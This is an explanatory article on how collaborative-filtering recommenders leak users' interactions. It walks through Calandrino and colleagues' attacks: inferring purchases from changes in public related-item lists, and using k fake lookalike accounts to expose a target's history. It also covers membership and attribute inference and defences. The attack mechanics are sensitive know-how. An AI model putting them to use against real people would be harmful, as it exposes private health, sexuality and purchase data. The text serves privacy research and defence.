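# Privacy leakage from user-item interactions in collaborative-filtering recommenders

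## The user-item graph and what it means for it to leak

Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person using patterns in many people's behaviour. Shops, music services and video platforms record who bought, rated or played what. Each record, called an interaction, links one user to one item. A program finds patterns in millions of interactions and uses them to rank the items a person has not yet tried. Because the ranking depends on what other people did, an observer may be able to infer what they did from it. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer et al., 2011) showed that an ordinary internet user could sometimes recover individual people's transactions from public recommendations.

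A list of the items someone has viewed can endanger that person. The Wall Street Journal (2023) reported that for at least a year some employees of the video app TikTok could find what they described internally as a list of users who watch gay content. Staff in three countries had warned that anyone who obtained it could blackmail people living where being LGBTQ+ is a crime, according to PinkNews' *TikTok kept list of users who watched LGBTQ+ content, former employees say* (2023). *TikTok sent sensitive data on U.S. users to parent company ByteDance* (Hadero and Tucker, 2024) notes that TikTok said it had since deleted the dashboard. Some employees had defended the list by arguing that watching the videos did not show that a viewer belonged to any group. Their reasoning is sound, since a viewer's sexuality can only be guessed from what they watched, but a blackmailer can use the guess even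 if it is wrong.

Ordinary purchases support the same kind of guesses. Berke, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, trained simple classifiers on the purchases of 4,248 American customers who had also answered a survey. Among people who lived alone and did not share their account, the diabetes classifier could be given one person with diabetes and one without, and it would rank the person with diabetes higher about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across the whole sample, where the survey asked about anyone in the household, the figure was only about 61%. Some single items were strong predictors. The estimated odds of diabetes were more than seven times as high for customers who had bought a disposal container for needles, and the odds of marijuana use were more than thirty times as high for those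 who had bought rolling paper.

The TikTok employees and Berke's team had the raw records. With a recommender, someone without the records may still be able to recover them from the system's output.

### The graph and its matrix

Suppose a shop has three customers and four products. Ana bought a blood-glucose meter, a cookbook and a tent. Ben bought the cookbook and the tent, and Cleo bought the tent and a novel. Write the customers down the left side of a page and the products down the right, and draw a line for every purchase. The seven lines form a user-item graph. Mathematicians call such a graph bipartite, because every line runs from one side to the other and none joins two customers or two products. The same data fit in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item:

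| | Glucose meter | Cookbook | Tent | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Ben | | 1 | 1 | |
| Cleo | | | 1 | 1 |

A service that collects ratings or play counts would replace the 1s with those numbers. An empty cell means only that the shop has no record, so Cleo may own a cookbook she bought elsewhere.

Real matrices are far emptier than this one. The customers in the study by Berke and colleagues bought 910,474 different products, which makes a matrix of nearly 3.9 billion cells, and their 1.8 million purchases could fill at most one cell in about 2,100. This sparsity matters for privacy because when each person holds so few of the items, even a small set of purchases may match only one customer, especially if some of the items are obscure.

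### Three ways to recommend from the graph

Item-to-item similarity is computed from the columns. The system gives each pair of items a score that reflects how often the same people buy both. One common score, the cosine, divides the number of shared buyers by the square root of the product of the two items' buyer counts. The meter has one buyer, Ana, and the cookbook has two, including Ana, so their score is 1/√(1×2), or 0.71. The meter's score with the tent, which Ana and two others bought, is 1/√(1×3), or 0.58. If Ben then buys a meter, the two scores rise to 1.00 and 0.82, and the meter moves from second to first on the list of items related to the cookbook. If Cleo buys it instead, the meter's score with the cookbook drops to 0.50, and the meter appears for the first time among the items related to the novel. The lists name no customers, but they change differently depending on who bought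 the meter. In a shop with millions of customers, each purchase changes the lists less, and the effects of different purchases overlap.

Most of what this family exposes is public. The related-items list is the "customers who bought this also bought" panel, and some sites have published much more. When Calandrino and colleagues surveyed them, the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing gave separate lists of common and obscure related books, in some cases with the exact number of users who owned both titles. Hunch, a recommendation site that asked its users personal questions, let anyone download the covariance of every pair of answers, which measures how much two answers tend to go together.

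Nearest-neighbour methods compare users' rows. To serve Ben, the system finds the k users whose histories most resemble his and ranks items by how many of those neighbours have them. With k set to 1, Ben's neighbour is Ana, who shares two purchases with him, while Cleo shares only one. The only thing Ana has that Ben lacks is the glucose meter, so the shop recommends it. If Ben can work out that the suggestion came from Ana, he has learned something about her health. The usual output is a personal top-K list of the K highest-ranked items for one account, though LibraryThing and the music service Last.fm have also shown people which other users resemble them. Jeckmans, Beye and colleagues point out in *Privacy in Recommender Systems* that people with unusual tastes run the greatest risk, because recommendations that draw on their data often draw on very few other users, which makes the source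 easier to identify.

The third family replaces rows and columns with embeddings, short lists of numbers that a model learns for every user and every item. The score of item i for user u is the dot product of their two embeddings:

s(u, i) = p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>

The recommender computes the score by multiplying the two embeddings position by position and adding the results. If Ben's embedding is (0.9, 0.2) and the meter's is (0.7, 0.1), the score is 0.63 + 0.02 = 0.65. A novel at (0.1, 0.8) would score 0.25, so it would rank below the meter. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the recorded interactions score well, commonly by making them score higher than user-item pairs with no record. Every purchase therefore changes the embeddings of its buyer and its item, and through the item, those of other buyers. Graph neural networks such as LightGCN also blend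 each node's embedding with those of its neighbours in the graph.

Customers of an embedding system normally see only a top-K list. The scores and embeddings stay inside the company unless it shares them with a partner or somebody steals them. In a federated recommender, training happens on users' devices, which keep the raw interactions and send model updates to the server. The updates are then also an output, and the server is the observer.

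Some systems work directly on the graph, without embeddings. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes a random walk that starts at a user, follows the graph's edges, and jumps back to that user with a fixed probability at each step. The system recommends the items the walk visits most often, in a top-K list that looks like any other system's from the outside.

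### Who can see what

An outside observer reads public pages, mainly related-items lists and bestseller ranks, and compares them from one day to the next. Calandrino and colleagues call this attack passive because the attacker puts nothing into the system.

Anyone who opens an account gets a personal top-K list and a way to influence it. An account holder can rate items of their choice for free, or pay to buy them, and watch how the recommendations change. They can also run several fake accounts at once. The account holder may also be someone close to the target. Jeckmans and colleagues give the example of a husband who shares a login with his wife and receives recommendations that reflect the present she bought him.

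Business partners such as advertisers, buyers of customer records and firms that analyse traffic receive data under contract. In December 2025 the hacking group ShinyHunters demanded a ransom for data on premium customers of the pornography site Pornhub. In a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025), three former customers confirmed that records about them were authentic, though several years old. The data included search and viewing history, according to Security Affairs' *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity*. Pornhub pointed to a breach at Mixpanel, an outside analytics company. Mixpanel denied that the data came from its breach and said that they were last accessed in 2023 by an employee account at Pornhub's parent company. On either account, a copy of the interactions had existed outside the service that collected them.

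The server operator usually holds the whole matrix, so it does not need to infer purchases. For example, a Virginia lawmaker obtained the file Amazon kept on him, and it showed which part of the Quran he had listened to on a particular day (Reuters, *The intimate private details Amazon knows about us*, 2021). Inference matters to an operator only when the system is designed to hide the interactions from it, as in a federated recommender, or when it wants something the records do not state, such as a customer's age.

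Security researchers describe the same differences as levels of access. Black-box access means seeing only a system's outputs, and white-box access adds its parameters or updates. He, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems*, that outsiders very rarely get white-box access to a deployed recommender. Most recent attacks therefore assume black-box access, while white-box studies concern federated systems or developers auditing their own models.

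Attackers also have their own knowledge, called auxiliary information. In most attacks on a particular person, it consists of some of that person's items. This information is easy to find. Calandrino and colleagues list as sources product reviews labelled "verified purchase", favourite books on Facebook profiles, and passages that readers post from a Kindle, which automatically identify the book. Much of this information is outside the control of the recommender's operator.

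### What an attacker may want

The attacker's simplest goal is to infer an unknown interaction. For example, the attacker knows that Ben bought the cookbook and the tent and wants to know whether he also bought the meter. In graph terms, this is link inference, deciding whether a line exists between two nodes.

Membership inference means determining whether the record of an interaction between user u and item i was in the model's training data. He and colleagues distinguish this from link inference. Suppose the shop trained its model on Monday and Ana bought her meter on Tuesday, or the engineers held her purchase back for testing. An attacker who infers the purchase has correctly recovered an interaction, but would be wrong to call its record a member of the training data. The two tasks have the same answer only when the graph under attack and the training graph are identical, so a published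 success rate means little unless the reader knows how the experimenters labelled their cases.

Membership can also concern a whole person, such as whether any of Ana's history was used in training. Learning that it was often reveals only that she uses the service. This is less specific than learning that she bought an HIV test, but it may still be serious if the service recommends clinics. The answer also depends heavily on whom the experimenters count as a non-member. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025) criticises earlier studies for treating everyone with a history as a member and using brand-new users, who have no interactions, as non-members. If the new users all receive the same bestsellers, an attack can score well by detecting whether a list is personalised, which is little evidence of whether a person's history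 was used in training.

Other attackers are more interested in the person than in the items. In attribute inference, they deduce an undisclosed property, such as gender, age or political view, from a user's interactions or from the recommendations the user receives. The inferred property can be wrong even when every interaction is recorded correctly, as the TikTok employees observed.

The remaining target is the item. An attacker may hold embeddings or records that identify products only by code numbers, and may want to know which product a vector represents, or at least its genre or category. If the attacker works out which vector represents the glucose meter, the codes in Ana's file reveal information about her health.

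### Inference and prediction

Recommenders often predict preferences correctly, so a correct guess about a user is not necessarily a privacy leak. An attacker who notices that Ben resembles Ana may guess that Ben, like her, owns a glucose meter. This is only a prediction, because it rests on Ana's purchases and would be the same if Ben had never bought a meter. A leak depends on a trace of Ben's own purchase. For example, if he buys the meter and its similarity to the cookbook and the tent rises that week, an attacker who knows he owns both may infer that he bought it. We can distinguish the two cases by deleting Ben's purchase and running everything again. If the attacker still reaches the same conclusion, it was a prediction rather than a leak.

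Calandrino and colleagues built their attacks around this difference. Their algorithms fail if the target is missing from the database, however many similar people it contains, and work better when it contains no similar people. The opposite is true of a predictor. In their tests, the attack also outperformed a statistical predictor that used the same published data.

Researchers outside recommender systems have argued the principle more fully. Smoking is known to cause cancer, so anyone who learns that a man smokes can infer that his risk is higher. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, hold that this inference does not violate his privacy, because it came from other people's data and would be valid even if he had never taken part in a study. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*,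 apply this idea to measurement. An "attack" that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy reveals nothing about any individual if 98% of construction workers are men and the attacker always answers "male". They therefore remove the target's record from the original data, run the best available predictor on the rest, and count only the attack's improvement over that predictor as privacy loss.

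How much an attack appears to leak can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Francis and Wagner reconsider a well-known attack on a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attack improved precision by 22% over the overall frequency of the hidden attribute, but by only 3% over its own results on patients whose records were not used to train the model. They also warn that an average over all targets can make an attack look harmless even when it fully exposes a few people. An earlier attack on Netflix ratings, for example, identified 2 of 50 targets with high confidence.

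A fair baseline is hard to build for recommenders because users' data are entangled. Two people with similar histories may get similar lists even if only one was in the training data, and a bestseller appears on everybody's list. He et al. conclude that a match between someone's past items and their recommendations is not by itself evidence of membership.

Not everyone accepts that prediction is harmless. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, found that earlier attribute attacks on machine-learning models did no better than imputation, which fills in the missing value from general statistics without using the model. They then varied how much the attacker knew, in one test asking the attacker to pick out the 100 hospital records most likely to belong to Hispanic patients. With 5,000 comparable records to learn from, imputation was right 62% of the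 time and an attack that used the model's internals was right 64% of the time. With only 50 records, imputation fell to 24% and the attack to 50%. Much of the information the attack drew from the model was about the population, and an attacker who lacks that information can use it to infer things about individuals, including people who were never in the data. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) adds that a realistic attacker who relies on imputation, with background data that do not quite match the target group, is likely to do worse than one who queries the model.

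These findings don't change the definition of a leak, but they show that a person can have two separate complaints. Ana may object that her own record leaked, in which case the right comparison is with the best guess anyone could make without it. Or she may object that the shop helped a stranger guess well about her, in which case the comparison is with what that stranger could have guessed without the shop. Deleting her purchases would resolve the first complaint but do very little about the second, because the stranger's guess comes from everyone else's purchases.

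## Recovering purchases from changes in public related-item lists

Calandrino and colleagues built an attack that infers a person's purchases from the changes they cause in a shop's public related-items lists. The attacker watches the lists for several items they know the target owns, and looks for another item that climbs several of those lists at about the same time.

### From snapshots to an inference

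The attacker saves the related-items list of each known item whenever the site updates it. Comparing two snapshots produces a table of changes called a delta matrix. It has a row for each candidate, meaning an item the target might have bought, and a column for each known item. Each cell records how far the candidate moved on that known item's list. The attacker then computes a score for each row. In the simplest version, the score is the number of lists on which the candidate appeared or rose. If the score reaches a threshold, the attacker concludes that the target acquired the candidate between the two snapshots, which also gives an approximate date.

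*Thwarting Passive Privacy Attacks in Collaborative Filtering* (Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan, 2014) gives a small example with eight users, eight items and related-item lists of three items each. The attacker knows from everyday conversation that Alice has items 2, 3, 7 and 8, and wants to know whether she also has item 6, which is sensitive.

| Known item | Its list before | Its list after | Movement of item 6 |
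|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7, 8, 3 | 8, 7, 6 | enters in third place |
| 3 | 8, 2, 6 | 6, 8, 2 | rises from third to first |
| 7 | 8, 2, 5 | 8, 6, 2 | enters in second place |
| 8 | 7, 2, 5 | 7, 6, 2 | enters in second place |

Item 6 scores four out of four, and the attacker correctly infers that Alice has it.

A real site is much noisier because each update combines hundreds or thousands of transactions, any of which can move a list. Counting lists is also a crude way to score when the known items share an audience. Most people who watched the first season of *The Office* on DVD also watched the second, so a film's rise on both seasons' lists is hardly better evidence than its rise on one. Calandrino's team therefore gave more weight to sets of known items that span several genres or include obscure titles.

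### Why obscure items give more away

The cosine score from the previous section shows why obscurity matters. In symbols, with n(a) for the buyers of item a and n(a,t) for the buyers of both a and t, it is

s(a, t) = n(a,t) / √(n(a) × n(t))

Suppose an attacker is curious about item t, which has 100 buyers. The attacker knows that the target owns item a, which is a bestseller, and item b, which hardly anyone has bought. The target now buys t. This raises the number of people who have bought t to 101, and adds one to the number who have bought both t and a and to the number who have bought both t and b.

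| Known item | Buyers | Shared with t, before and after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 | 50, then 51 | 0.0500 | 0.0507 |
| b | 20 | 2, then 3 | 0.045 | 0.067 |

The similarity between t and a grows by 1.5%, and the similarity between t and b grows by 49%. On b's list, t moves above every item whose score is between 0.045 and 0.067, but on a's list it moves above only items that scored less than 0.001 higher. If someone who owns neither a nor b buys t, both scores fall by about half a percent.

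The obscure item also narrows down who could have bought t. If a sale of t causes a rise on b's list, the buyer must be one of b's 20 owners, whereas any of 10,000 people could have caused a rise on a's list. If t rises at the same time on the lists of two or three obscure items, the attacker can look for someone who owns all of them, and a few uncommon items are often enough to identify one person. Changes on the list of *To Kill a Mockingbird* mostly reflect the combined behavior of many readers.

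### Published covariances and delayed updates

On Hunch, the attacker could track the published covariances between answers instead of positions on a list. If N people use a site, the covariance of answers a and t is

cov(a, t) = n(a,t)/N − n(a) × n(t)/N²

When a person who has already given answer a also gives answer t, the covariance between a and t rises by (1 − n(a)/N)/N. When a person who did not give answer a gives answer t, it falls by n(a)/N². In a database of 100,000 people, a tenth of whom gave answer a, the rise is 0.000009 and the fall is 0.000001. Changes this small would rarely reorder a list, but an attacker can see them if the site publishes exact values. If nine people without answer a also gave answer t, they would cancel the rise caused by the target, so a change in a single covariance is weak evidence. The attacker therefore looks for an answer whose covariances with many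 of the target's known answers rise at the same time.

Hunch's slow updates made the attack harder. It had about 5,000 possible answers, and therefore 12.5 million pairs, which it refreshed in chunks over roughly two to three weeks. The covariances between one pair of questions might change on Tuesday and Friday, and those between another pair on Thursday. An attacker who compared Monday with Tuesday would find many covariances unchanged only because Hunch had not yet recalculated them.

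To deal with the delay, the researchers could fill each cell of the delta matrix with the first or largest change within a longer window, instead of always subtracting one day's values from the next. They also looked for rises in the covariances between the known answers to work out which of those answers had reached the published statistics. Only these "propagated" answers count as evidence.

The attacker then calculates a support and a score for each candidate answer. Support is the number of propagated known answers with which the candidate's covariance rose, and the score is that number divided by the total number of propagated known answers. In one of the researchers' settings, a candidate needed a score of at least 70% and support from just over half of the known answers. Suppose the attacker knows 30 answers, 20 of them have propagated, and a candidate's covariance has risen with 16.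 The candidate passes, with a support of 16 and a score of 80%. If only five answers had propagated and the covariance had risen with all five, the score would be 100% but the support would be too low, so the attacker would keep waiting. If more than one answer to the same question passes, the attacker chooses the one with the most support.

### Yield and accuracy

The experiments measure yield and accuracy. Yield is the number of inferences the attacker makes per user in an observation period, whether right or wrong, and accuracy is the percentage that are right. The researchers preferred yield to a count of correct inferences because an attacker can control how many guesses to make but not how many will be right. For Hunch, where the number of questions is fixed, they express yield as a percentage of the secret answers. A stricter threshold lowers the yield and generally raises the accuracy.

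Inferences do not always have to be highly accurate to cause harm. A single reliable one may reveal an illness, but several doubtful ones can also hurt someone if they all support the same conclusion. An insurer that sets prices by risk can act on such evidence without proof, and so can a spouse who already suspects an affair.

### Hunch

Hunch gave the strongest results, though from a very small test. Five volunteers each answered 20 multiple-choice questions about themselves. The researchers treated 15 of each volunteer's answers as known and tried to recover the other five. The paper reports that, at its most cautious, the attack recovered a third of the test users' secret answers without an error. If those users were the five volunteers, who had 25 secret answers in total, that is about eight answers.

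The attack on Hunch also required the attacker to interact with the target user as well as observe. The attacker had to send that user links to chosen questions and get them all answered at about the same time. The paper does not discuss how an attacker would persuade a user to do this.

In a larger test, the researchers simulated nine users but lost one user's data. Each of the other eight had 30 known and 10 secret answers to questions with at least four options. When the attack had to guess every secret answer, it was right 78% of the time. It did better on questions that few other people were answering that week, and it made fewer errors when more answers were known.

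The researchers then compared the attack with a predictor that used the same public statistics but ignored how they changed. For each secret question, the predictor chose the answer X with the largest product

P(X | Y<sub>1</sub>) × P(X | Y<sub>2</sub>) × … × P(X | Y<sub>n</sub>)

where the Ys are the known answers. Each factor is the share of people giving answer Y who also give answer X, which anyone could calculate from Hunch's covariances and answer frequencies. At thresholds low enough to force an answer to every question, the attack averaged 73.75% accuracy and the predictor 33.75%. Over 80 secret answers, that is 59 against 27.

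The gap shows that the attack detected recorded answers rather than just guessing typical ones. Its size is harder to interpret because of how the researchers simulated users. If 42% of real users answered "North America" to a question, a simulated user gave that answer with a probability of 42%. As described, this procedure draws each answer independently, so a simulated user's known answers would contain no clues to the secret ones. Real people's answers are correlated, and a predictor relies on those correlations, so it would probably have come closer to matching the attack in a test on real people.

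### LibraryThing and Last.fm

LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, had over a million members and updated its related-item lists daily. The researchers chose three very active users who were adding 30 to 40 books a month, took 200 random books from each collection as known items, and watched for four months. They counted a rise only if it was on the list of a less popular book. The attack made 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 at 90%. If these totals cover the whole four months, the attack found about a fifth of the books each user added at 50% accuracy and about a twenty-fifth at 90%.

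Many of the errors came from public libraries, whose accounts on the site each held thousands of books. A new book seldom rose on the related-item lists of more than 20 of the target's known books, and a large library could easily own all of those. When the library added a new book, the attacker saw the same pattern as if the target had added it.

On the music service Last.fm, the researchers followed nine people with long public listening histories and used each person's 500 most-played tracks as known items. Last.fm published lists of up to 250 similar tracks, but several of its practices made the attack difficult. It tended not to publish lists for unpopular tracks, where one listener's effect would be largest, and it allowed no more than two tracks by the same artist on a list. It also rescaled the scores on each list so that the highest was 1, which made them hard to compare across lists.

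Last.fm was also changing its recommender during the experiment. It normally updated its lists about once a month, but the researchers saw only one update in six months, after about four months of listening. One person's plays had to stand out against those of millions of others over that period, and the new algorithm may have moved tracks for reasons unrelated to anyone's listening.

For this update, the researchers described each candidate by 16 features, such as its starting position, how far it moved and the popularity of the known tracks whose lists it moved on. They then trained a program on the other users' data to estimate the chance that an inference was correct. For one listener, the loosest setting they report produced 2,612 inferences, of which 557 (21.3%) were correct. Stricter settings produced 27 correct inferences at 50.9% accuracy and 7 at 70%. For another listener, accuracy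 was only 34.1% at a setting that produced 31 correct inferences. One setting gave five of the nine users at least 100 correct inferences each, with accuracy above 9% for all five but above 31% for only one of them.

### Amazon

The researchers could not check their inferences on Amazon because they had no access to purchase records. They followed 999 prolific reviewers and treated the items each had reviewed, more than 120 on average, as known purchases. This information was imperfect because customers can review things they bought elsewhere and leave many purchases unreviewed. For the 539 active reviewers, they collected the top ten related items for each known item every day for a month.

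A purchase of B by someone who owns A can have the same effect on the two items' similarity as a purchase of A by someone who owns B. Amazon also published a sales rank for every item, which helped distinguish the two cases because the item that just sold should rise in rank, especially if it rarely sells.

The attack produced 290,182 inferences, or about 540 for each active customer in a single month. Most must have been wrong, because few people buy that many items in a month. Only 787 had support from at least five known items. The researchers then looked for customers who later reviewed an item the attack had inferred, and they describe three such customers.

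"Mr. Smith" (the names are invented) had written more than 100 reviews, many of them of gay-themed books and films. On day 19 of the experiment, one gay-themed film was absent from the related-items lists of five products he had reviewed. By day 20 it was on all five, and by the next day its sales rank had improved from just under 50,000 to better than 20,000. He reviewed the film within a month. The other cases involved an older R&B album and a fantasy film. Each rose or appeared on three lists around the time its sales rank improved.

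This evidence suggests that the attack can work, but not how often. The paper does not report how many similar inferences were wrong, and it could not have, because customers can buy items without reviewing them. All three people were also buying the kind of thing they usually reviewed, so a good recommender might have suggested the same items, though it could not have supplied the purchase dates. Later papers have sometimes overstated the result. For example, Chen and colleagues credit the attack with over 90% accuracy on Amazon, where no one measured its accuracy.

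### A simulated recommender with Netflix data

To test the attack with complete records, the researchers built their own recommender from a film-rating dataset that Netflix had released for a competition. They recorded only whether a person had rated a film, not the rating itself. Their system computed cosine similarities between films and published a list of 50 related films for every title, with exact similarity scores. It updated the lists daily.

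The researchers drew 10,000 people at random from the 460,000 in the data, made half of each person's ratings public, and attacked everyone with at least 100 public ratings. About 1,570 people qualified, and together they rated around 1,510 films during the test month, July 2005. The attacker could see each person's total number of ratings and used it to skip days when someone rated more than five films. This made the test harder, because random guesses at popular titles will sometimes be right on a day when someone rates a hundred films.

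When the attack made as many inferences as there were ratings, 22% were correct. With stricter settings, it recovered 7.5% of the ratings at 80% accuracy and 4.5% at 90%, averaged over ten random samples. At 90% accuracy, it correctly identified about 68 ratings, or one for every 23 people it targeted. Most people therefore had no ratings exposed that month, but the attacker could be fairly confident in the inferences the attack did make.

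This simulation is better evidence than Hunch that the attack differs from prediction, because it used real people's histories. The researchers ranked all the films for each person with a predictor based on the same cosine scores. At least half of the attack's correct inferences were films that the predictor had ranked outside that person's top 1,000. Obscure films were also more likely to be exposed than popular ones, as the worked example suggests.

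### How far the results reach

The experiments on live sites involved five volunteers and eight simulated users on Hunch, three people on LibraryThing and nine on Last.fm. The LibraryThing and Last.fm users were chosen for being unusually active or having long histories, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary members. Arvind Narayanan, one of Calandrino's co-authors, wrote when the paper appeared that the attacks had worked on only a small proportion of users outside Hunch.

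Larger sites also protect their users better, because each purchase is mixed with more purchases by other people. The Netflix simulation used 10,000 people for this reason. With all 460,000, dozens of people would have rated both films in a typical pair (weighted towards popular films) on the same day. The number of items also matters. Netflix had 17,770 films and Amazon had millions of products, so even a very large shop can sell some products so rarely that a single sale is visible. No experiment has measured how much is exposed this way, because the only test on a shop of that size had no purchase records to check against.

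The attack also cannot reveal anything a person did before the attacker began monitoring the lists, as Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*. An attacker who starts today cannot learn that someone bought a book about divorce last year, unless the attacker can find old copies of the lists. Hidano's team had to inject fake accounts to reach older behaviour.

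No replication on a live recommender appears to have been published. Calandrino (2012), in *Control of Sensitive Data in Systems with Novel Functionality*, reports the same experiments and figures as the original paper. In 2020, Hidano and colleagues still described the attack as the state of the art and knew of only one other earlier study that tried to infer users' private behaviour from a recommender. *I Know What You're Buying* recovered purchases from a live site, eBay, but did so by matching buyers' public feedback pages with those of sellers.

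Hunch removed the covariances from its public interface soon after the experiment, for reasons that Narayanan said were unrelated to the research, and Last.fm was already replacing its algorithm during the study. The success rates therefore reflect what these sites published around 2010, and an attacker today would have to measure them again. The basic weakness remains wherever a site publishes detailed lists and updates them often.

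### Publishing less

Calandrino and colleagues suggested shortening the lists, one of several changes that would make the attack harder without redesigning the recommender. Items near the top are usually strongly related to the item on the page, and one purchase seldom moves them, while the order further down is less stable. Shortening the lists helps less with rare items. If a product's first buyer also owns b, which has 20 buyers, the product's similarity to b is immediately 1/√20, or 0.22, more than three times the score that t reached in the worked example. Unless the shop ignores pairs with so few shared buyers, the new product could immediately appear near the top of b's list. The Amazon cases came from ten-item lists, so shortening the lists to ten items would not have prevented them.

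A site could also hold back purchases of rare items and use them to update the lists only a few times a year. The weak results on Last.fm, after four months of plays had arrived in one update, suggest that this would help, although the change of algorithm makes it impossible to say how much. Sales ranks would need the same delay, since a single purchase can sharply change a rare item's rank. But a forgotten book that suddenly became popular would then take months to appear beside the other books its new readers like.

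Avoiding recommendations across genres would protect people with unusual combinations of interests, but it would also remove some of the surprising suggestions that make a recommender useful.

Rate limits slow data collection, but they are more useful against monitoring thousands of people at once than against following one person. Hunch allowed 5,000 queries a day for each registered developer key, but the attack needed only 500 to 2,500 a day per target, and an attacker could easily get more keys. A limit low enough to stop someone from following one person would also block many legitimate uses.

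The most direct remedy is to let customers opt out, but the opt-out Amazon offered did not address this attack. It let customers exclude a purchase only from their own recommendations. To protect their privacy, Amazon would also have to exclude the purchase when computing the related-item lists it shows to everyone else. If many customers chose that option, the recommendations would get worse.

Adding random noise is another possible defense, which a reader proposed when Calandrino wrote about the work online. Calandrino agreed that noise would make the inferences harder, but warned that without a formal guarantee, someone might devise a cleverer attack that still worked. He knew of no method with such a guarantee that could keep up with a recommender's constant updates while preserving the quality of its suggestions. Chen and colleagues later tested a simple form of noise, adding small random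 amounts to users' ratings before computing the lists. By their measure, the worst-case chance of a successful inference could still be 100%.

### Altering the lists before release

Chen's team proposed leaving the ratings alone and editing the lists. Before publishing a new set, their program looks for items that have appeared or risen since earlier releases and checks what an attacker could conclude from each movement. For every possible set of known items B, it calculates

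(number of people who have everything in B and also t) / (number of people who have everything in B)

and requires the result to stay at or below a chosen limit, δ. In the miniature example, two of the eight users have all four of the known items, and both also have item 6. The ratio is 100%, so the program would have to hide some of the movement.

The worked example shows how selective this can be. After the new purchase, 51 of a's 10,000 owners have t (about 0.5%), compared with 3 of b's 20 owners (15%). With δ at 10%, as in most of the tests, knowing that someone owns a creates no problem by itself, but t's rise on b's list has to be hidden. Hiding it also protects against an attacker who knows any larger set of items that includes b, because the attacker no longer sees t move on all of the lists.

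To hide a movement when item t was already on the list, the program can put t back in its old position or lower, which Chen and colleagues call permutation. If t is new to the list, its presence alone is a clue, so the program replaces it with another item that creates no new risk. Finding the fewest places to intervene is computationally hard, so the program approximates the answer by repeatedly choosing the list whose alteration would remove the most remaining risks.

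Chen and colleagues tested the method on two film-rating datasets, MovieLens (1 million ratings by about 6,000 people) and Flixster (8.4 million ratings by about a million people). The method kept the calculated risk below δ and left most of the lists unchanged. Preferring permutation to suppression preserved more of the original recommendations and in most cases took less than half the time.

The program's guarantee covers only comparisons between each release and a fixed number of recent ones, three in the standard tests, so an attacker who saves older copies can make comparisons that the program never checked. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker sees only the lists, whereas Amazon published sales ranks and Last.fm published scores. Because the ratio measures how common t is among people who own the known items, the program also treats a good prediction as a leak. If half the people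 who own a novel also own its sequel, the program will hide the sequel's rise on the novel's list, although anyone could have guessed that a reader of the first book might buy the second.

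## Recovering a person's items with fake lookalike accounts

Calandrino and colleagues also described an attack on nearest-neighbour recommenders, which base each user's recommendations on the histories of the k most similar users. The attacker creates k fake accounts and gives each one the items they know the target has. If the recommender then picks the target as a neighbour of those accounts, it will recommend the target's other items to them. Unlike the passive attack, which has to wait for the site's public lists to change, this one can reveal purchases made long before the attack began.

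### How the fake accounts isolate the target

Suppose a shop sets k to 3, and an attacker knows 8 of the 50 items that a customer has bought. The attacker opens three accounts and buys those 8 items with each. The cosine score between two customers is the number of items they share divided by the square root of the product of their purchase counts. Any two fake accounts have the same 8 items, so they score 8/√(8 × 8), or 1. The target scores 8/√(8 × 50), or 0.40, with each fake account. Another customer with 50 purchases, 3 of them among the 8, scores 3/√(8 × 50), or 0.15.

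Each fake account's three neighbours are therefore the other two fake accounts and the target. The shop normally leaves out anything the account already owns, and the other two fake accounts own nothing else, so every recommendation comes from the target's remaining 42 purchases. If a glucose meter appears, the target must have bought one, because the shop recommends only items that a neighbour owns and neither of the other neighbours owns a meter.

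A list of ten items shows only part of the target's history. To see more, the attacker can add those ten items to the fake accounts, and the shop will recommend others in their place. This also raises the target's match score to 18/√(18 × 50), or 0.60. Calandrino's team pointed out that an attacker can also edit the fake histories to reuse the accounts against other people. At the time, Netflix users could edit their histories by changing old ratings, and Amazon customers could do so by using the opt-out.

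The attacker needs exactly k accounts. If k is 3, a single fake account would have two strangers among its three neighbours, and the attacker could not tell whose purchases were on the list. With four fake accounts, each would resemble the other three more than it resembled the target, so the list would contain nothing new. An attacker who does not know k could add accounts until the new recommendations stop, then remove one. But if the shop fills empty places with bestsellers, the attacker may mistake those bestsellers for the target's purchases.

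An attacker who already has a user's past ratings may need only one fake account to track what that user rates next. In an example from *Differentially Private User-based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Based on K-means Clustering* (2018), the attacker copies the past ratings into a fake account and works out from its recommendations which item the user has just rated. If the attacker can also see how the similarity between the two accounts changes, they may be able to work out the rating itself.

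### Why eight items might be enough

Calandrino and colleagues estimated that about eight known items would be enough for the attack on a site with hundreds of thousands of users, but they did not test it. They based the estimate on *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008), which examines how few items it takes to single out one person's record.

Suppose no other customer owns more than a tenth of the target's items, and the attacker knows eight of those items, picked at random. The chance that a particular customer owns all eight is at most 0.1<sup>8</sup>, or one in 100 million. Even among 500,000 customers, the chance that anyone does is no more than 0.5%. More generally, the number of known items needed is

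m = log(N/ε) / log(1/p)

where N is the number of customers, p is the largest share of the target's items that anyone else owns, and ε is the risk of a false match that the attacker will accept. With p at 0.1, a site with ten times as many customers requires only one more item. The result depends much more on p. If some customers own half of the target's items, an attacker who accepts a 1% risk needs 26 items instead of 8.

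Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that eight film ratings, with dates known to within two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of the records in the Netflix competition data, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong. But their attacker had a copy of the whole anonymised dataset and could choose how to compare records, giving more weight to rarely rated films. An attacker with fake accounts has to rely on the shop's similarity formula.

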